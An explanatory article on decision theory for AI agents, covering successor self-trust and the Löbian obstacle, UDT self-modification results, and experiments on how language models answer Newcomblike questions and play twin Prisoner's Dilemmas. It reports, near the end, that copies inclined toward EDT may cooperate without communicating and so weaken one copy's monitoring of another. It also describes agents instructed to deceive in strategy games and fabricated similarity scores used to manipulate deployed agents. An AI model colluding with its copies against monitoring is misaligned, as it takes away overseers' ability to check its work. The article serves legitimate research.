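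Self-binding can also cost money. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's two-box sale, a CDT agent pays 20 cents to stop itself from making a purchase it could simply decline. *Coherent Care* (2026) describes an agent as many decisions that serve a shared purpose, much as the parts of an animal's body do, and argues more generally that good advice shouldn't set these decisions against one another. A causal theorist may accept this as an aim for designers and still hold that two-boxing in July is rational. This reply defends CDT as a theory of advice, but designers would still lack a procedure that the agent would keep.

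### Proving that a successor is safe

In early work on stability, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) considered an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing important. One possible action is to build a successor, which might be an improved version of the agent. The successor follows the same rule and uses the same logic, such as Peano arithmetic (PA).

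Write S(a) for "action a is safe".

1. The parent can read the successor's code and prove that if the successor does a, then PA proves S(a).
2. To approve the successor, the parent must show that if the successor does a, then S(a) is true.
3. The obvious link is □S(a) → S(a), for every action the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this link only for actions that it can already prove safe.

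If PA proved the link for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. So the parent cannot approve a successor just because it reasons the way the parent does, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

The parent could instead predict and check each of the successor's actions. But then the successor could only do what the parent had already thought of, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle* therefore requires the parent to establish that it can trust the successor without predicting its exact actions.

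A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker logic, but then the logic weakens with each generation, and the chain must end after finitely many generations, however strong the first logic is. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this limit. One adds an unknown number k to the logic, and an axiom that lets the agent trust proofs as long as k is above zero. With each generation, k falls by one. The starting value of k can't be proved within the logic, which is consistent with k being arbitrarily large, so the chain can be as long as one likes. However, it isn't clear what an agent would mean by believing in such a number. Another method uses an endless sequence of logics in which an agent using one logic can trust proofs in the next, but the first logic in the sequence proves that standard set theory is inconsistent.

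*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) suggests that basic tiling may work if the agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly.

### From proofs to expected utility

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but didn't go on to prove that any probabilistic agent is stable. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018) tried to do so for an agent that chooses both an action and the program that will run next. Its argument that the agent will keep choosing programs of its own kind needs four conditions:

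- The agent expects the same utility from "whatever action I take" as from the particular action it does take.
- The environment is fair.
- The agent can work out what a rival program would do next.
- The agent trusts the probabilities it will have later.

The third condition matters even in a fair environment. Suppose the environment rewards a certain dance. The agent only partly remembers the steps, but another program contains them all. The agent then has a reason to turn itself into that program, unless it can compute that program's next step and copy it.

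A CDT agent fails the first condition when it plays matching pennies against a strong predictor. It keeps losing and seeing that the other choice would have won, so it learns to choose at random. It then expects that heads and tails would each win half the time, yet it expects to win nothing by playing whichever one it chooses.

The post's author calls the proof unsatisfactory. The argument fails if the agent sometimes explores at random, but without exploration the conditional probabilities it relies on may become meaningless. Readers also questioned the fourth condition, and the author became less confident in it during the discussion.

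### A model of self-modification

*Understanding Trust*, the March 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues, studies the two versions of UDT. In its model, some actions are self-modifying, meaning that they force the agent to respond to certain observations in a particular way. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to.

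Suppose that on Monday the robot can rewire itself to take one box on Tuesday. The policy "rewire on Monday, take both boxes on Tuesday" leads to the same behaviour as "pretend to rewire on Monday, take one box on Tuesday". The second is the *effective policy* of the first. In general, one finds the effective policy by replacing each self-modification with a pretence of it, and the policy's later responses with those the self-modification would have forced, until no self-modifications remain. Demski and colleagues assume this process always ends in a single policy, which excludes endless loops of self-modifications and conflicting ones.

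Their first theorem assumes *policy fairness*. If eff(π) is the effective policy of π and u is utility, then

E[u | my policy is π₁] = E[u | my policy is π₂] whenever eff(π₁) = eff(π₂).

UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once. Instead of any policy that includes self-modification, it could choose that policy's effective policy, which has the same value and contains no self-modification. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

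Policy fairness excludes some predictors that would be easy to build. Suppose a predictor reads the robot's code on Monday and predicts what the robot would do on Tuesday if its code were never edited. The robot could carry code that takes one box, let the predictor read it, and then rewire itself to take both. It would collect $1,001,000, compared with at most $1,000,000 without rewiring. Even an agent running UDT 1.1 would modify itself here.

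Demski and colleagues object to the theorem for a different reason. UDT 1.1 settles every response in one calculation, so its later selves have no reasoning left to do that the agent would need to trust. This goes against the Vingean principle.

### When the agent chooses one response at a time

An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, while still uncertain about the others, so it can have good reason to modify itself. In the example with red and green buttons, an agent that is confident it presses red on the other occasion presses red now too, and collects only $5. If it could press green and also rewire itself to press green next time, it would, because that would be worth $10.

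One way to exclude such cases is to assume that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, UDT 1.0 rates each of that policy's responses at least as highly as the agent's own response. Together with policy fairness, this implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. If it did, the agent's effective policy would be just as good overall as its own policy, so the agent would have to rate the pretence at least as highly as the modification, contradicting the strict preference. But Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because the agent trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are already well coordinated.

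Their main theorem replaces it with five assumptions:

1. *Limited self-modification.* Each self-modification changes exactly one response, to some other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
2. *Fine-grained fairness.* Modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to and already having the response that the modification would have forced.
3. *Faith in joint argmax.* Take the best pair of responses to two observations. The agent must expect at least as much when it knows only that its second response will be "the one from the best pair" as when it knows which action that is.
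4. *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that the response UDT 1.0 would choose for the second observation by itself is also the one from the best pair.
5. *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what UDT 1.0 will choose.

The proof starts with a self-modification that the agent could make now to force some later response.

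1. By fine-grained fairness, the modification is worth the same as the pretence combined with that later response.
2. This is worth no more than the best pair consisting of an ordinary action now and any response later.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now combined with "whichever later response belongs to the best pair".
4. By action coordination, the agent can replace that phrase with "whichever later response UDT 1.0 chooses".
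5. The agent already knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, so this adds no information. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action now.

The modification is therefore no better than the best ordinary action. Unlike the theorem for UDT 1.1, this result lets the agent trust its later choices without knowing what they will be.

### How much the assumptions demand

Faith in joint argmax is the most doubtful assumption. Suppose an agent's best option tomorrow is to take door A, which it values at $100. If it leaves the choice until tomorrow, it expects only $90, because it hasn't worked out which door it will choose. It would then gain $10 by rewriting itself now to take door A. To have no reason to rewrite itself, the agent must expect at least $100 from a choice it hasn't yet identified. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing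 the move, and admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

The assumption also allows the agent to expect too much. If it expected $110 from tomorrow's choice, it would see no reason to rewrite itself, even though the best door is worth only $100. A theorem of this kind can show that an agent trusts itself without showing that this trust is justified. A bad prior causes a similar problem, since UDT judges modifications by the same prior it uses for everything else. *Coherent Care* considers the need to supply a prior a disadvantage of UDT compared with CDT and EDT.

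The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations, and this self-reference can lead to contradictions. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues described a way to avoid them, but it requires more computation than any real machine could do.

Letting the agent change only one response at a time is also a severe limit, because a real edit to a program usually changes many at once. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax this limit considerably, but they think some limit will remain for agents that learn, since an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in any finite time. The model also assumes that every self-modification is certain to work. An alternative version of the theorem uses a simpler form of faith in one's choices, but requires that learning one response never changes which other response is best. The red and green buttons violate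 that condition too.

Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They would like to use logical induction to replace the idealised agent with one that has limited computing power. An agent that is still working things out would need a policy that covers its possible states of belief, but a sentence describing all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence to which it has assigned a probability. Demski and Martín Soto's version of UDT for such agents didn't lead to a stability theorem. The 2025 paper lists further conditions, such as requiring the expected values of two quantities to add up to the expected value of their sum, and conjectures that they would be enough to prove one.

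### Later work

Demski's second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the separate class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, the paper instead gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation, and Demski considers it an incremental improvement. This is closer to a real machine's situation, where an ordinary action such as running a heavy calculation might damage the hardware. According to notes posted by abramdemski (2025), the paper grew out of Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of UDT might communicate with one another, and Demski's first informal proof was wrong.

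Progress has been slow. Demski wrote in the funding proposal that he knew of nobody else from the earlier research who was still working on the problem, and he warned that such abstract work often takes decades to find applications. According to *Abram Demski*, his profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He is instead modelling trust between two logical inductors that update in the ordinary way. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents the progress of AI. He wants to find out when the first should trust the second.

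## What AI systems do without a settled decision theory

While research on self-trust has moved slowly, companies have built highly capable AI agents without programming them to follow CDT, EDT or FDT. Most of these agents are based on large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and then get further training on tasks. The agents may still face choices where these theories lead to different actions, since many copies of one model can run at once and interact. Researchers study what models do in such cases by asking them about Newcomblike problems and having them play games.

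### What models say

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of handwritten multiple-choice questions about Newcomblike problems. Its current version, DTBench, has 537 questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test understanding, such as by asking what CDT would recommend in a given situation. Random guessing would get 40 percent of them right. The other 130 ask about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. These have no correct answers, so researchers record whether each answer agrees with EDT or CDT.

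The 2024 study found that models with a better understanding of the theories tended to favour EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in the company's recent models. When a model did more computation before answering, both its understanding and its agreement with EDT rose. The questions that test understanding are now almost too easy, since Fable 5 answers 98 percent of them correctly, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026).

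A model whose answers match EDT's may not accept EDT, because FDT gives the same answer to most of the attitude questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it chose FDT's answer ten times. Mythos 5 therefore gave the answer it attributed to FDT in 100 of the 102 cases. No expert has labelled FDT's recommendations for these questions, so the model may have been wrong about some of them.

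Better models may favour one-boxing because they are responding to stronger arguments for it, because their training data included more text from online forums where FDT is popular, or because they give the answer they predict their developers want to hear. Rejecting CDT has a correlation of 0.97 with understanding among Anthropic's models, but only about 0.55 among OpenAI's. This difference suggests that capability alone doesn't explain the trend, and that the way a company trains its models also matters.

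The answers also depend on the wording of the question. In one informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think. Some attitude questions also measure views on other subjects. One question is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that the agent she is training will behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT recommends. Answering "no" counts as agreement with CDT, but it could simply reflect the view that assistants have no such duty.

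### What models do when told they are similar

A model that recommends one-boxing may still defect against a copy of itself. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested nine models in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own* (2026). They told each model how similar it was to the other player, using scores from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and recorded ten decisions at each score. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

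Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. The other three behaved differently:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- GPT-4o mixed the two moves at every score and became only slightly more cooperative as similarity rose.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but returned to constant defection at higher scores.

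Some of the models explained their choices with an expected-value calculation. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. Many models treated the score X as the probability that the other player would make the same move, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Then

- cooperate: 2X
- defect: 1

so cooperation is better when X is above 0.5. In a few cases, the model instead assumed that the other player would otherwise make the *opposite* move. Defecting is then worth X + 3(1 − X) = 3 − 2X, and cooperation is better only when X is above 0.75. With scores in steps of ten, the first assumption predicts cooperation from 60 percent and the second from 80 percent, which matches the range in which the six models switched.

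Kundu and colleagues use this reasoning to define a *similarity equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy if they expect each other player to make the same change with probability b. When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, the players must choose whatever is best for them all to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only symmetric similarity equilibrium once b exceeds one half. For some games and values of b, no similarity equilibrium exists.

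The definition describes the behavior of many of the models, whether or not that behavior is right. GPT-5.4 mini's written reasoning was often closer to CDT, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker that the model couldn't influence, even at 100 percent similarity.

### Other explanations for the cooperation

Cooperation in this experiment doesn't prove that a model reasons by EDT or FDT. Both theories recommend cooperating with a close enough copy, so the game can't distinguish them. A model might also cooperate because it falsely believes that its choice causes the other player's, in which case CDT would recommend cooperating too. Or it might be repeating what people have written about such puzzles.

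Another possibility is that the models care about the other player. Kundu and colleagues had a separate model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important throughout, while maximising the total payoff was mostly absent. The argument that similar reasoners will make the same choice became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96 percent of cases. This is evidence against altruism as the main explanation, although a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its choice.

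The strongest evidence for a less principled explanation comes from tests with meaningless similarity scores. The researchers told five of the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that such a score was irrelevant, but they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when it reached 100 percent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the random scores much as they did to meaningful ones. Gemini 3 Flash and two other models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

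Matching coin tosses are no evidence about the other player's move, so EDT gives no reason to cooperate. Part of the effect must therefore come from the word "similar" itself. Some models also cooperated much less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of *difference*, although a correct calculation would give the same result under either description.

The researchers then measured how similar the five models really were on four sets of questions. They either compared the models' answers directly or had each model judge the other's answers and reasoning. The models saw the resulting score and played each other. The table shows their average payoffs, where constant cooperation would give 2 and constant defection 1:

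| Questions used | Score from comparing answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomblike problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Very hard exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models answered the Newcomblike exam questions so differently that they almost always defected when they saw the measured similarity score. When they judged similarity for themselves, they rated each other as highly similar and mostly cooperated. The exam questions are presumably more relevant to a Prisoner's Dilemma than a personality test is, yet they led to less cooperation.

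People can manipulate a model that trusts such scores. If someone falsely tells it that the other player is identical to it, it cooperates and gets nothing, while the other player defects and gets 3. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated similarity scores this way against deployed agents.

### Models that write and read strategies

Models can also play games where the players see each other's code, which researchers previously studied mostly with hand-designed programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such code. They gave models only the source code of 239 programs written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of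 the time, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

They then had agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and in each stage the agents wrote new programs that played a ten-round game. Before writing, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous stage. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

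The instructions affected the programs. Agents told to deceive tried exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. Agents told to avoid deception relied heavily on defences against exploitation and copied their opponents' strategies more than other agents did.

These games show that models can write and respond to strategic code, but not which decision theory a model follows. An opponent can punish defection in later rounds and read the agent's program before writing its own next program. Cooperating therefore has good causal effects, so a CDT agent might cooperate too.

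Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaces the programs with short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with the other or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Each of nine strategies plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. A player who receives v units gets a payoff of ln(1 + v), so

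- sharing costs the dictator ln 61 − ln 31 = 0.68
- being shared with is worth ln 31 = 3.43 to the other player

A strategy can therefore share about five times for each extra share it receives without lowering its total payoff. The most successful strategy, called Mirror, shares only with strategies that would share with it. Its total payoff is 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for never sharing.

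When Mirror meets its own copy, both copies could share or both could take everything, and either outcome is consistent. Löb's theorem settles a similar question for two FairBots, but here Opus 4.6 simply judged that Mirror shares. This is more flexible than a proof, and Glass notes that it also tolerates differences in wording. In a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's code, analysing the opponent worked so badly that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Opus 4.6 was interpreting strategies it had been given, so its results are weak evidence of how it would choose for itself.

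### How training can change a model's decision theory

A model's attitudes may change during training even if nobody intends it. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning favours causal decision theory (CDT) because many algorithms reinforce whichever actions cause higher reward. Training a model by having it play the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself would be a clear example.

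Suppose mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. The model plays 16 times, and the training procedure scores each move by its average payoff against the other 15. If 12 runs cooperate and 4 defect, the scores are

- cooperate: (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 = 0.47
- defect: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60

The average over all 16 runs is 0.75. The procedure reinforces moves that score above average, so the model learns to defect. Defection scores higher than cooperation however many runs cooperate, so this continues until every run defects and scores 0. If all had cooperated, each would have scored 1.

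In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 in this way. It was one of the six models that had cooperated when told the other player was very similar. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. Of its answers to the 130 attitude questions, 24 moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, it answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, compared with none before training.

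The training therefore changed the model's stated views as well as its play. But the researchers had designed it to make this effect easy to produce, and companies are unlikely to train models on so many twin Prisoner's Dilemmas. More capable models have so far tended to move away from CDT, so any pressure toward it in ordinary training has not been strong enough to reverse that trend.

### Do designers need a decision theory?

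Some AI safety researchers doubt that work on idealised agents will help with the first very powerful AI systems. They point out that UDT and logical induction contribute little to understanding AlphaGo, which plays Go, or OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and that ordinary knowledge of machine learning is more useful. On this view, designers will first build systems only moderately more capable than people, and can make them safe by improving current training methods. Those systems could then help solve the theoretical problems before anyone builds much more powerful ones.

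Defenders of the research reply that nobody expects an AI to contain an explicit copy of UDT. They compare decision theory to the theory of gravity, which isn't enough to build a rocket but makes it much easier to predict where one will go. Similarly, a designer who understands how to reason well about copies can recognise when a trained system gets it wrong. The sceptics answer that an equally useful theory of ideal agents may not exist, or that researchers may not find it in time.

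The plan to let AI solve the problem depends on how well models can judge philosophical arguments. Cooper and colleagues measure this ability because they hope AI will help with such work. Their index combines DTBench with tests of whether a model is consistent and whether it rates arguments as experts do. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 in August 2026, and they estimate the highest achievable score is about 91. Models are therefore more reliable at identifying what each theory recommends than at telling good arguments from bad ones, which is the skill needed to choose between theories. But scores have risen steadily, and the researchers expect models to approach the limit on rating arguments within a year or two.

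A capable agent might notice that its decision procedure is costing it money and correct it, which is another reason for optimism, but the correction can depend on the faulty procedure. A CDT agent that rewrites itself will still take both boxes if the predictor copied its code before the rewrite. The agent may also make an irreversible mistake before it has thought the matter through. For example, if two agents commit to incompatible threats, they may understand the error too late for it to help either.

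Making each agent's goals close to human goals doesn't remove the problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. People want the quality to be as high as possible. Each agent wants this too, but an agent also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, and each gets a bonus of 2 if they choose the same quality.

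If both choose 7, each gets 9. But either could choose 6 instead and get 10. The other would then do better by choosing 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each agent 2 and people nothing. If the agents are copies that take their similarity into account, they can both choose 7.

Anthropic notes that models inclined towards EDT may cooperate with one another without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy of a model to monitor another. A designer may want copies to cooperate when they provide a service but not when one is checking the other's work. Ordinary training might not produce that combination by chance, so designers may have to aim for it.

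A designer who had settled on a theory would still need a way to build an agent that follows it. Conitzer and Oesterheld wrote in 2023 that the philosophical literature gave little guidance on this, even for a theory as well known as EDT. In the Kimi experiment, training changed how the model reasoned about its copies, but moved it towards mutual defection. Nobody has shown how large the effect would be in ordinary training.
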